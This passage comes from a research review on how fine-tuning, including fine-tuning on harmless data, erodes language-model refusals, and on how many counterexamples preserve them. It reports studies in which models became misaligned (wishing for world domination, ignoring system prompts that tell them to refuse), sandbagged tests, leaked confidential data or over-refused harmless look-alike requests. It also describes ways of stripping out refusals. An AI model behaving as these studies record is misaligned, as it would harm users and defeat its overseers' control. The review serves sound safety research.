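| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14.3% | 57.1% | 3.2% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 43.4% | 66.1% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 63.3% | 72.4% | 13.7% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 58.3% | 86.0% | 6.0% | 3.1% |
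| GPT-4o mini, code | 30.1% | 42.0% | 40.1% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.2% | 77.8% | 19.9% | 3.2% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, which Hahm and colleagues describe as a loss of safety. On web tasks, however, two of the three models also refused slightly more often. Before training, Qwen neither completed nor refused about 83% of harmful web tasks, so it must have failed at most of them in some other way. Training also made the models better at harmless web tasks. Much of the rise in Qwen's and GLM's harmful web completions could therefore come from greater skill.

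The results for code are better evidence that refusal itself weakened, because refusals fell in all five models, by 3 to 17 points, and greater skill wouldn't explain that. But the study doesn't compare these models with versions trained on the same demonstrations plus refusals, so it can't show how much of the fall came from leaving refusals out.

These results contrast with those of Cao and colleagues, who found that training on narrow tasks such as maths and medical questions mostly left refusal intact in chat. Agent demonstrations also cover narrow tasks, but they show the model carrying out instructions, so they may be more like the instruction datasets that weakened refusal in that study.

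The changes inside the Llama agent resemble those in the chat models. Before training, all its refusals of harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". After training, words that start carrying out the task became much more probable. Probes still detected signs of harm in the request, but the signal was weak at the start of the reply.

Starting the trained agent's reply with "I can't" made it refuse every harmful web task, but also cut its success on harmless web tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%. Guo, Chen and colleagues restored refusals in a similar way without this check on harmless requests. The drop suggests that a fixed opening can restore refusals partly by making a model decline any request. Hahm and colleagues then searched automatically for better openings, which raised refusals by an average of 68 points on web tasks and 45 points on code tasks, and lowered success on harmless tasks by only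 about 2 points.

### Tools can lower refusal without any training

Agents' low refusal rates come partly from the setting. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refuse less often when they have tools available, and less often still when the prompt directs them to use those tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta (2026) gave five models the same harmful requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools. A model that refuses reliably in chat may therefore be much less reliable as an agent, even with the same weights.

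Whether an agent refuses also depends on the options it has. According to *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark when they worked as plain tool-calling agents. When given a safety-reasoning step and a special function for refusing, they refused more than 90% of the harmful tasks. They also refused 19% and 24% of the harmless tasks, which they had never refused before.

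Hahm and colleagues compared models in the same setting before and after training, so the presence of tools can't account for the changes they found. It could explain why some of their models refused so little before training.

### Other safety behaviour in agents

Training on harmless tool use can also affect behaviour other than refusal. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 harmless examples that consisted of tool calls and their results, with no reasoning in between. In a test scenario where the model could leak confidential information, it did so in 15.5% of runs, up from 4.6%. The rate was 11.0% when a different model had written the training examples and 7.3% with a public tool-use dataset.

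Results differed between the three datasets even though all of them consisted of harmless tool use, which suggests that the lack of refusals isn't the whole explanation. The leaking rates come from a single prompt, and the same models showed no scheming in separate tests.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), however, found signs that safety training could last through later training for helpfulness. The researchers had expected the later training to undo it, as often happens in chat. They studied legitimate requests that an agent could carry out in a risky way, such as by acting without checking first. Avoiding a careless action is different from refusing a harmful request, so this finding doesn't contradict the falls in refusal on code tasks.

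Some developers now include refusals in agent training from the start. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes one such method, AgentAlign, which combines refusals of harmful agent tasks with multi-step demonstrations of harmless ones.

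## Why does the effect spread beyond the subject of the data?

Training Llama-3.1-8B on everyday instructions about recipes and letters changed how it replied to a user who wanted to rob a bank. The effect can spread this way because the same weights produce every reply, but that doesn't explain what replies about recipes and replies about robbery have in common. Researchers have offered two main explanations.

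One reason is that every reply begins at the same place in the chat template, and its first few tokens largely determine whether it will be a refusal. Training that changes how replies begin can therefore affect responses to requests on any subject.

The second explanation is that the model learns the character of an assistant that would write the training replies, and shows that character in situations the data never covered.

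The two explanations make different predictions. If the effect depends on the openings of responses, then protecting those openings during training should preserve refusals, and the rest of the model's behaviour should change little. If the model infers a character from the data, its behaviour should change in other ways too, including how it describes itself. The same data should also affect models differently depending on what they had already learned about assistants. Both explanations could be partly right.

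### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how replies begin. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a chat version of Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

The researchers then started each reply from the base versions of both models with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma. Such an opening usually leads to a refusal in ordinary text too, so safety training can achieve a lot just by making the opening more likely.

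To see whether it had done more than that, they compared each chat model with its base version at every position $k$ in a set of harmful answers. The measure was the KL divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

where $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far. It is zero when the two models give every next token the same probability. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

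The usual training methods don't teach a model to stop a harmful reply once it has begun. People who write example replies don't start helping with a crime and then stop partway. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no practice at recovering from one.

Harmless data can disturb these openings even if it contains no refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned to begin ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas datasets of conversation summaries or database queries go straight to the answer. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a 95% chance and the dataset's opening a 0.1% chance. In the first training step, the gradient of the loss pushes the logit of "Sure" down with a strength of 0.95 and that of the dataset's opening up with a strength of 0.999, close to the maximum of 1 for a single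 example. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured the gradients on both datasets and found them much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

Most of the increase in harmful compliance came in the first ten steps of training. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on conversation summaries raised its harmful compliance from 1.5% to 22.1% after ten steps and to 25.5% after more than 600. With database queries, it reached 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% after the full run. The researchers suggest that the large early updates overshoot and also disrupt the openings of refusals.

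### Protecting the opening

They tested this idea by changing the training loss to limit how far the first five tokens could move. If fine-tuning has multiplied the probability of a target token by $r$, the new loss multiplies the usual gradient for that token by

$$w = \frac{2}{1 + r^{\beta}}.$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the limit stricter. For the second to fifth tokens, $\beta$ is 2, so a token that has doubled in probability gets only 40% of the usual push. For later tokens, $\beta$ is 0.1, and a token that has doubled in probability gets 97% of the usual push.

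At the start of training, $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, so the limit has no effect. The researchers therefore added a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises over the first ten steps. The table shows Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance with harmful requests under the limit alone, the warm-up alone, and both together.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Warm-up only | Limit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
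| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

Qi, Panda and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the limit on early tokens, which is right for the deliberately harmful datasets they also tested but not for the harmless ones. With conversation summaries, the warm-up alone produced nearly all the improvement, and the limit achieved almost nothing without it. This is good evidence that abrupt early updates weaken refusals, but weaker evidence that the first tokens are special, because a warm-up slows learning at every token. The result also suggests that a simple change in training settings could prevent much of the damage, at least in this model.

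In another test, the researchers trained the model on 256 safety examples. In about half of this training, the reply began harmfully and then turned into a refusal. Later training on conversation summaries raised the treated model's harmful compliance to only 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original. Refusals that can begin partway through a reply may be harder to train away. But the treated model also had more safety training overall, and the test didn't include a model trained on the same number of ordinary refusals instead.

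A change in openings doesn't always weaken refusals. Worked maths solutions don't begin with "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" either, yet training on GSM8K weakened refusals only slightly in this study. A new opening probably weakens refusals only if it could also start an answer to a harmful request, as the earlier comparison of instructions and maths problems suggested.

### One task, or replies alone

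Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that fine-tuning a model on a single task usually produces a general assistant. They began with base models, which often continue an instruction instead of following it. Given a request for a tiramisu recipe, for example, a base model might write a request for a cake recipe. They trained each model on one kind of task, such as writing a poem from its title, and then gave it instructions of all kinds.

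A language model compared the replies with those of a version trained on LIMA, a set of 1,030 varied instructions and replies. The table shows how often each model won; 50% would mean equal quality.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
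| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| LIMA replies without the instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |

The model trained on maths problems gave an ordinary explanation when asked how US states got their names. Often the only trace of its training was that it ended a reply with the marker that introduces the final number in GSM8K solutions.

Chess was the exception, because models trained on it replied to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways. If so, how the training examples began helped determine whether the model would do anything other than its training task.

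The last row is more surprising, since those models' fine-tuning data contained no instructions. Base models can already match replies to instructions, so fine-tuning only had to make text that looks like a reply more probable. Llama-2-7B gave the right reply a higher probability than a reply to a different instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the version trained on full LIMA examples.

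The researchers also got a base model to follow instructions without training it, by using three rules to adjust its next-token probabilities. The rules made the reply more likely to end as it grew longer, penalised repeated words, and raised or lowered 15 particular words by fixed amounts. Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with these rules. The words they lowered included "I", "We" and "Should", because the base model had been using these to refuse ordinary requests by mistake. So a fixed change to a few words, applied regardless of the request, can reduce refusals, which fits the mechanical explanation. The study didn't test whether the model would also comply with harmful requests.

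An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, show that such changes don't affect all requests equally. They also trained base models on replies without the requests that had prompted them, but added up to 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary replies. With 500 refusals added to Alpaca replies, Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate rose from 42% to 88% for unsafe requests, but only from 17% to 32% for harmless requests with similar wording.

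The added refusals gave the reason for refusing, such as a rule against helping with violence, so the model could match them to suitable requests, as it did with other replies. This fits the mechanical explanation only if training spreads more than a preference for certain words. Training can make a type of reply more available everywhere, while knowledge from pretraining influences which requests trigger it.

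### Refusals that nobody taught

Some base models refuse harmful requests before any safety training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and counted replies that opened with common refusal phrases. The base models refused 48% on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

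In two of the three models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model seemed to use the same refusal direction as the chat model. Adding that direction to the base model's activations produced more refusals, and removing it almost eliminated them. Safety training in these models apparently strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already created.

That mechanism may have come from other chatbots. Recent pretraining data can include chatbot conversations, and developers may filter it for safety or add text written by earlier models. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, learned from text collected before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were blunter, though, and removing the refusal direction didn't stop them. Steering it towards refusal often made it say it didn't understand or couldn't help.

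In a further test, reported in the discussion below *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data, refused only 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt described the speaker as an assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, although many of these refusals were again claims of incompetence. The weights were the same in both tests, so the description alone made the difference. One commenter pointed out that assistants in ordinary text often refuse harmful instructions. Another added that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman".

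A model trained on chat data without refusals still has some tendency to refuse or comply. An and colleagues found that base models trained without any added refusals still refused between 13% and 43% of unsafe requests on average, depending on the model and dataset, though one of the datasets, Alpaca, may have contained a few refusals of its own. A model can still draw on what it learned in pretraining about how assistants behave.

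### Inferring a character from examples

To infer what kind of assistant it is, a model would have to draw a general conclusion from its training data and apply that conclusion when the prompt doesn't mention it. Researchers call this out-of-context generalization and have shown several forms of it.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained a base version of GPT-3 on descriptions of seven imaginary chatbots. According to one description, a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, but the training data contained no German replies. The researchers then asked the model how Pangolin would reply to a question in English, without mentioning German.

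Repeating each description 300 times had no measurable effect. With 300 differently worded versions of each description, the model did the right task 17% of the time, compared with about 2% before training. Accuracy rose further with model size and when the data included demonstrations by other chatbots. When the model had to combine two facts, such as which company made the chatbot Pangolin and which language it speaks, the best score was only 9%.

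In a follow-up experiment, Berglund and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B a small reward for positive film reviews and a much larger one for replying in German, which the prompt never mentioned. After 500 steps, a model already trained on text about the chatbot Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time, while a model without that training never found the larger reward. Reinforcement also made the behaviour more general, so the first model tended to reply in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

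Models can also draw conclusions that no single training example states. If many examples each give the distance from an unnamed city to a known one, a model could identify the unnamed city. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues, tested this ability on five tasks. Fine-tuned models could state the hidden fact directly and use it in new tasks without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

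The same ability extends to a model's own behaviour. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models can describe behaviour they have learned from examples that never describe it. A model can therefore learn something general enough to state in words, as the second explanation requires.

All of these experiments put the relevant facts or behaviour into the training data. They don't show what a model infers when the data contain no refusals and no requests that call for one. As the earlier calculations showed, strict and permissive assistants would both answer requests that don't call for a refusal.

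Cautious and indiscriminate assistants might also differ in how they answer ordinary requests. Suppose cautious assistants add a warning to one ordinary reply in five, and indiscriminate assistants add one to one reply in twenty. Fifty ordinary replies without a warning would then favour the indiscriminate assistant by $(0.95/0.80)^{50}$, or more than 5,000 to 1, even though no request called for a refusal. Worked solutions to maths problems rarely need a warning from either kind of assistant, so they would shift the odds much less. A model that inferred character from style could therefore refuse less often after training on everyday instructions than after training on maths.

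Some of the earlier evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. He et al. sharply increased compliance with harmful requests just by turning harmless replies into lists, and a list format does little to suggest an unscrupulous assistant. In the tool-use experiments, the model that learned to ask before irreversible office actions often failed to ask before paying in an online shop. If it had learned that it was a careful assistant, the habit should have carried over better.

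An experiment that changed what models were trained on before fine-tuning gives stronger support to the second explanation. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the principles they were meant to follow, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values because the earlier documents were different. Both models were fine-tuned on the same openings, so openings alone can't explain the difference. The effect of data without refusals might likewise depend on what a model has already learned about assistants, though this experiment concerned values in general.

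### Emergent misalignment

A model can become malicious on unrelated subjects after fine-tuning on bad advice about one narrow topic. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, following work by Betley and colleagues in 2025. OpenAI found that training on wrong answers in any one of many narrow subjects caused it, while training on correct answers did not. The misalignment also appeared in a reasoning model that was rewarded during reinforcement fine-tuning for giving incorrect information or writing insecure code.

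OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes earlier work in which researchers looked for internal features that became more active after a model was trained on bad advice. Several of these features related to misaligned characters and helped cause the model's misaligned replies. This is closer to a change in the model's character than to a change in the first few words of its replies.

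The effect may spread because a general solution can be easier to learn than a narrow one. Suppose two adjustable weights affect how bad the advice is. One is active for every question, the other only for medical questions, and fitting the training data requires a total change of 1 on medical questions. Changing only the medical weight takes a step of length 1. Changing both by 0.5 fits the data just as well with a step of only $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$. Gradient descent makes the shorter change because both weights affect the error equally and so receive equal updates. Half of the change then appears on every other subject. If the general weight had twice as strong an effect on the output, 80% of the change would carry over.

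Purely medical data would not correct this, because both solutions fit the data equally well. A general tendency to answer could spread from harmless requests in the same way. But a chat model already answers nearly all harmless requests, so data that merely lack refusals leave little error on that point for training to correct. Training on bad advice requires a large change in a model that normally gives good advice, whereas training on data without refusals requires a large change mainly in style and in the openings of responses, where Qi, Panda and colleagues found the largest gradients.

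OpenAI's models did not become misaligned when trained on the control sets of correct answers, which presumably contain few refusals. Omitting refusals is evidently not enough to produce a malicious character.

A model that earlier training has already changed may react differently to new data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, trained to comply with every request, gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before any further training. Some kinds of further training, including training on harmless data written by people, raised that rate to as much as three times its original level. The harmless data seem to have amplified a tendency that the compliance training left behind, but the researchers don't know whether other models would react the same way.

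### Models trained to comply with everything

Helpful-only models offer the clearest comparison, because their developers train them on requests that call for a refusal. Researchers need these models to test for dangerous abilities, since an ordinary model may refuse the tasks. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) examines five existing helpful-only models. Three are versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two are Jinx, which is based on Qwen3-32B, and a newer Qwen model whose refusal direction was removed by directly editing its weights.

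Some of these models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Jinx's answers sometimes suggested dangerous or criminal actions or expressed a wish for world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 showed much milder signs, such as answers expressing a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Most of the models also supported users who expressed delusions.

These changes go well beyond refusal, but not all of them suggest that the model inferred a character. The edited Qwen model was also somewhat misaligned and endorsed delusions, even though removing a direction gives a model no examples to infer anything from. A commenter on the post suggested that disturbing a safety-related direction might affect other behaviour that overlaps with it. Another commenter had found the opposite in their own short study, where such edits left a model's other tendencies largely intact.

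Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often disowned their harmful replies when a user asked about them afterwards, which is even harder to reconcile with a new character. A model that had learned the character of an assistant that helps with anything should have stood by those replies. Most of the models also kept complying with harmful requests when a system prompt instructed them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. An obedient assistant would have followed that instruction too. Both results look more like a broken refusal mechanism than a new character.

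The developers of these models have not published how they trained them, so the researchers trained their own. They fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on compliance data, first with supervised learning and then with reinforcement learning, and added maths problems to preserve general ability. The resulting models showed many of the same faults. Misalignment generally grew as training went on, and the models very often expressed regret when asked.

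The effect also crossed languages. The training was entirely in English, but the Qwen models complied with harmful requests in Chinese too. They also became less likely to refuse questions on subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, even in Chinese, although the compliance data didn't cover those subjects. A change that only made the English words "I can't" less likely couldn't have done this. The mechanical explanation therefore has to concern an internal state that leads to refusal in any language. An inferred character would cross languages too, so this result doesn't favour either explanation.

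### What happened without compliance data

The researchers then repeated the supervised training with the compliance data replaced by the same amount of harmless data. Harmful compliance stayed low, and no severe misalignment appeared. The faults therefore came mainly from the examples of complying with harmful requests, and fine-tuning on data that merely lacked refusals was not enough to cause them. Harmless data can still weaken refusals, however, as the everyday instructions that Cao and colleagues used did in nearly every run.

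Another experiment came closer to testing the effect of merely leaving refusals out, by training base models only on maths problems written as conversations. As in the study by Hewitt and colleagues, the models learned to follow instructions on other subjects. Yet some of them often refused harmful requests, though neither the maths problems nor any earlier safety training had taught them to. If an absence of refusals taught a model that assistants never refuse, these models should have complied. Instead, they seem to have kept what they had learned about assistants in pretraining.

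Base models trained on compliance data often showed worse misalignment than safety-trained models did after the same kind of training. Earlier safety training may therefore partly protect against the broader effects, even when it can't preserve refusals.

The commenter who had run a separate study reported that tone also mattered. Models trained on neutral replies to harmful requests became much less misaligned than models trained on obedient or enthusiastic ones. The second explanation predicts this, since an enthusiastic reply to a harmful request reveals more about the assistant than a neutral one. But an enthusiastic reply also begins differently, so the result doesn't rule out the first explanation.

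### Training on a described character

If the faults come partly from a muddled character, describing a clearer one should reduce them. The researchers wrote a constitution, a document that sets out how a helpful-only assistant should think and behave. They added questions and answers about it to the compliance data, and also trained some versions of the model on synthetic documents based on it.

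| Behaviour | Compliance data alone | With a described character |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment on ordinary questions | some, generally growing during training | reduced |
| Regret after complying | very common | reduced, and very rare with the documents |
| Complying despite a system prompt to refuse | common | reduced |
| Endorsing users' delusions | common | still common |

The models still complied with almost all harmful requests, so the description changed the character that went with compliance but not the compliance itself. This is the study's best evidence for the second explanation. Anthropic reports a similar benefit in ordinary models: documents about Claude's intended character, examples of good replies to difficult questions, and varied reinforcement fine-tuning each reduced misalignment in tests unlike the training data.

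The models didn't pick up every behaviour the researchers wanted from the described character alone, so the researchers had to specify some, such as obeying a system prompt that asks for refusals. When asked whether they had been trained to be harmless or helpful-only, the models often gave the wrong answer. The versions trained on documents were also more likely to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, when a good score would have interfered with a goal. Helpful-only models in general often answered a bereaved user's question without mentioning the bereavement, which ordinary models rarely did.

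### How to separate the explanations

When training data merely lack refusals, the evidence favours the mechanical explanation. Refusals weakened within ten training steps, a gentler start to training prevented most of the damage, and reformatting harmless replies made a large difference. The best evidence that models infer a character comes from data containing bad advice, compliance with harmful requests or descriptions of an assistant. A model can infer a character directly from such data, but only indirectly, through style, from data that only omit refusals.

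One experiment could test both explanations. Researchers could first train half the copies of a chat model on documents about assistants that refuse harmful requests, and the other half on documents about assistants that never refuse. They could then train all the copies on the same harmless requests, with no refusals among the replies. In each group, the replies would keep the model's usual openings for some copies and replace them for others. If openings drive the effect, refusals should weaken mainly in the copies trained on new openings, regardless of the documents used earlier. If the model infers a character, the documents should matter more.

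Another check would be to ask the copies whether they refuse harmful requests. If a copy answers that it does, and then fulfils such requests, it would have lost the habit of refusing without changing how it describes itself, much like the helpful-only models that expressed regret about their replies.

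## How many counterexamples are needed, and what must they show?

Adding counterexamples, in which the model declines where declining is right, should help it keep its ability to decline, whether openings or character explain why that ability is lost. The model answers nearly everything if there are too few counterexamples, and over-refuses if there are too many or they are the wrong kind.

### A few hundred safety examples

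In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of how many counterexamples are enough. They trained the base model LLaMA 7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions, then read 50 of its replies to malicious instructions and found 44 unsafe. They repeated the training with up to 2,000 safety examples added. Each example paired a harmful instruction with a safe reply, usually a refusal, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

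| Safety examples | Share of the mix | General quality | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30.2 | most malicious instructions fulfilled |
| 100 | 0.5% | 31.2 | harm starts to fall |
| 500 | 2.4% | 34.2 | harm much lower |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 30.8 | harm much lower |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 33.0 | harm low, but frequent over-refusal |

The quality column shows the percentage of replies that ChatGPT rated above those of an older OpenAI model. The differences in this column are within the margin of error, so the test detected no loss of quality from the safety examples.

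Adding safety examples also made the model over-cautious. With 2,000 of them, it gave over-cautious replies to more than half of the 50 requests tested from XSTest, a set of harmless requests, such as how to kill weeds, that resemble harmful ones. The researchers suspect that the training data had too few of these harmless look-alikes.

LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B gave similar results. All three were base models, though, so the experiment measures what it takes to teach refusal. Preserving a model's existing tendency to refuse may take less.

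Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tried much larger shares of safety examples, training four base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples mixed with between 256 and 2,048 safety examples. The safety replies contained either only a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", or only the reasons for refusing. The table shows how many harmful requests, and how many harmless requests that resemble them, Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled after training.

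| Safety examples | Share of the mix | Harmful, stock refusals | Look-alikes, stock refusals | Harmful, reasons only | Look-alikes, reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20% | 3% | 48% | 2% | 71% |
| 512 | 33% | 0% | 32% | 2% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 1% | 24% | 3% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 67% | 1% | 16% | 2% | 70% |

With 256 examples, harmful compliance was already close to zero, so adding more could barely reduce it. More stock refusals only made the model refuse more harmless requests. Llama mostly avoided this when the replies gave only reasons, but the other three models still scored 7 to 11 points lower on the harmless look-alikes with the largest number of examples than with the smallest.

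### Share or number?

In both studies the number of safety examples and their share of the data rose together, so we can't tell from either study alone which of the two matters. Bianchi's team saw over-cautious replies to more than half of the look-alikes with 2,000 examples at a 9% share. Kim and Kim trained Llama on 256 examples, each a stock refusal followed by reasons, at a 20% share, and it failed to fulfil 61% of look-alikes. An eighth as many examples did at least as much damage at about twice the share, which suggests that the share matters rather than the number. The evidence is weak, though, because the models and judges differed.

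There is also a reason to expect this. Suppose each ordinary reply lowers a model's margin in favour of refusing a new harmful request by $a$, and each counterexample raises it by $c$. If counterexamples are a share $s$ of the data, the average change per example is

$$s\,c - (1-s)\,a,$$

which is zero when $s = a/(a+c)$. If a counterexample has 30 times the effect of an ordinary reply, a share of about 3% keeps the margin steady. If it has only 10 times the effect, the share has to be about 9%. Maths problems that barely affect refusal would need almost no counterexamples. Real effects shrink as a model learns, so these figures are only illustrative, but the size of the dataset has dropped out of the condition.

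The number still matters for variety. One refusal copied 500 times has the same share as 500 different refusals, but covers only one situation.

The share of safety examples in the training data also depends on when they are added. Guo, Chen and colleagues restored refusals with 10 safety examples, which were all of the data in that stage of training.

### One example, for a model that already knows

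*AbstentionOPSD* (November 2026) used a single problem, the fewest counterexamples on record. The task was to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, given the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the rate before it.

The method uses two copies of the same model. One copy stays frozen and sees the problem $x$ together with an instruction $c$, which tells it to answer if the information is sufficient and to abstain if it isn't. The other copy sees only the problem. It writes 32 attempts $y$ at each of ten training steps, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the frozen copy by reducing

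$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $T$ is the length of the attempt. Nobody labels the problem as unanswerable. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on 744 questions about maths, history and graduate-level science.

| Version | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained needlessly |
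|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Original model with the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Trained on 672 unanswerable problems | 83.4% | 89.1% | 1.2% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
| Trained on the payphone problem with the rate restored | 45.8% | 90.3% | 0.0% |

The last two rows differ by one sentence in the training problem. Restoring the missing rate removed the whole gain, so practice at payphone arithmetic can't explain it. (Another solvable problem did raise abstention to 60.9%, so the frozen copy's instruction may sometimes have an effect without a missing premise.)

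The training signal was larger than "one example" suggests. The model wrote 320 attempts, and training compared each token of each attempt with what the frozen copy would have written. The instruction alone had also raised abstention to 74.8%, so the model already had most of the ability, and the training made it available without the instruction.

Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model with less existing ability, rose from 53.5% to 64.1% after the same training. Giving it the instruction instead worked better (69.6%).

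The choice of problem also mattered. Of six other unanswerable problems, each used alone, four raised abstention to about 80% and two left it almost unchanged. *AbstentionOPSD* proposes picking the problems on which the two copies disagree most at the start. This rule ranked those six in the right order, but it placed the payphone problem 541st out of 599, even though that problem worked better than all six. A developer relying on a single example would therefore need to test it first.

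The number of counterexamples needed therefore depends heavily on what the model already knows. A few training steps can change the behaviour of a model that already recognises missing information or harm, whereas the chat models that Hsiung and colleagues built from base models needed thousands of safety examples.

Knowing more about a harmful subject doesn't necessarily help a model learn to refuse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed unwanted knowledge from pretraining data and found that the filtered models generalized better from refusal training than unfiltered ones. Earlier work on toxic language had found the opposite, that models exposed to less of it were harder to train to handle toxic requests. Recognizing a dangerous request probably takes far less knowledge than fulfilling it, which could explain why filtering didn't hurt refusal training in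 the 2026 study.

### Deleting examples or rewriting them

Besides adding counterexamples, a developer could find the existing examples that most affect declining, then remove them, give them more weight or change their replies. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared these options on the same examples.

They chose the examples with influence functions, which estimate how a small increase in the weight of one training example $z$ would change a behaviour $f$:

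$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z).$$

Here $f$ is the average log-probability of abstaining replies to 300 held-out questions, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. This method resembles the gradient ranking that He and colleagues used for harmful answers, with a correction for curvature.

The researchers trained four base models on 64,000 examples and selected 1,600 (2.5%) from each end of the ranking. One group was expected to encourage abstention and the other to discourage it. Deleting either group, or doubling its weight, had weak and unstable effects. Some effects were the opposite of those expected, and none was reliably larger than the effect of treating random examples the same way.

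Next they kept the 1,600 requests and replaced the replies with short abstentions drawn from a pool of 80. The table shows how often the models then abstained on unanswerable test questions.

| Model | Original data | 1,600 random replies rewritten | "Encouraging" group rewritten | "Discouraging" group rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
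| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting also reduced abstention when the new replies were stock promises to comply. The effects of rewriting generally grew as the rewritten share rose from 1.25% to 5%, whereas deletion and reweighting showed no such pattern.

The column for random replies has exactly as many abstentions as the columns to its right, but the models abstained only 0 to 5 points more often than with the original data. Many of the examples chosen by influence concerned unanswerable questions, including some that the original reply had answered anyway. The same number of counterexamples therefore has a much larger effect when the questions give a real reason to decline.

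The version of OLMo2-7B that abstained most declined to answer more of the unanswerable questions, but the share of its abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 68%.

### Absence is weaker than contradiction

The clearest comparison comes from a test on refusal by Luo and colleagues. They took the 1,600 training examples, 2.5% of the data, that should most encourage OLMo2-7B to refuse harmful requests. Deleting these examples barely changed the model's safety score on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, which fell from 0.84 to 0.83. Keeping the requests but rewriting the replies as promises to comply halved the score to 0.42.

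The training loss helps explain the difference, because a reply the model already expects changes its weights much less than an unexpected one. Deleting an example removes training on behavior the model had mostly learned already, often from other examples too, whereas rewriting it trains the model on behavior it had not learned.

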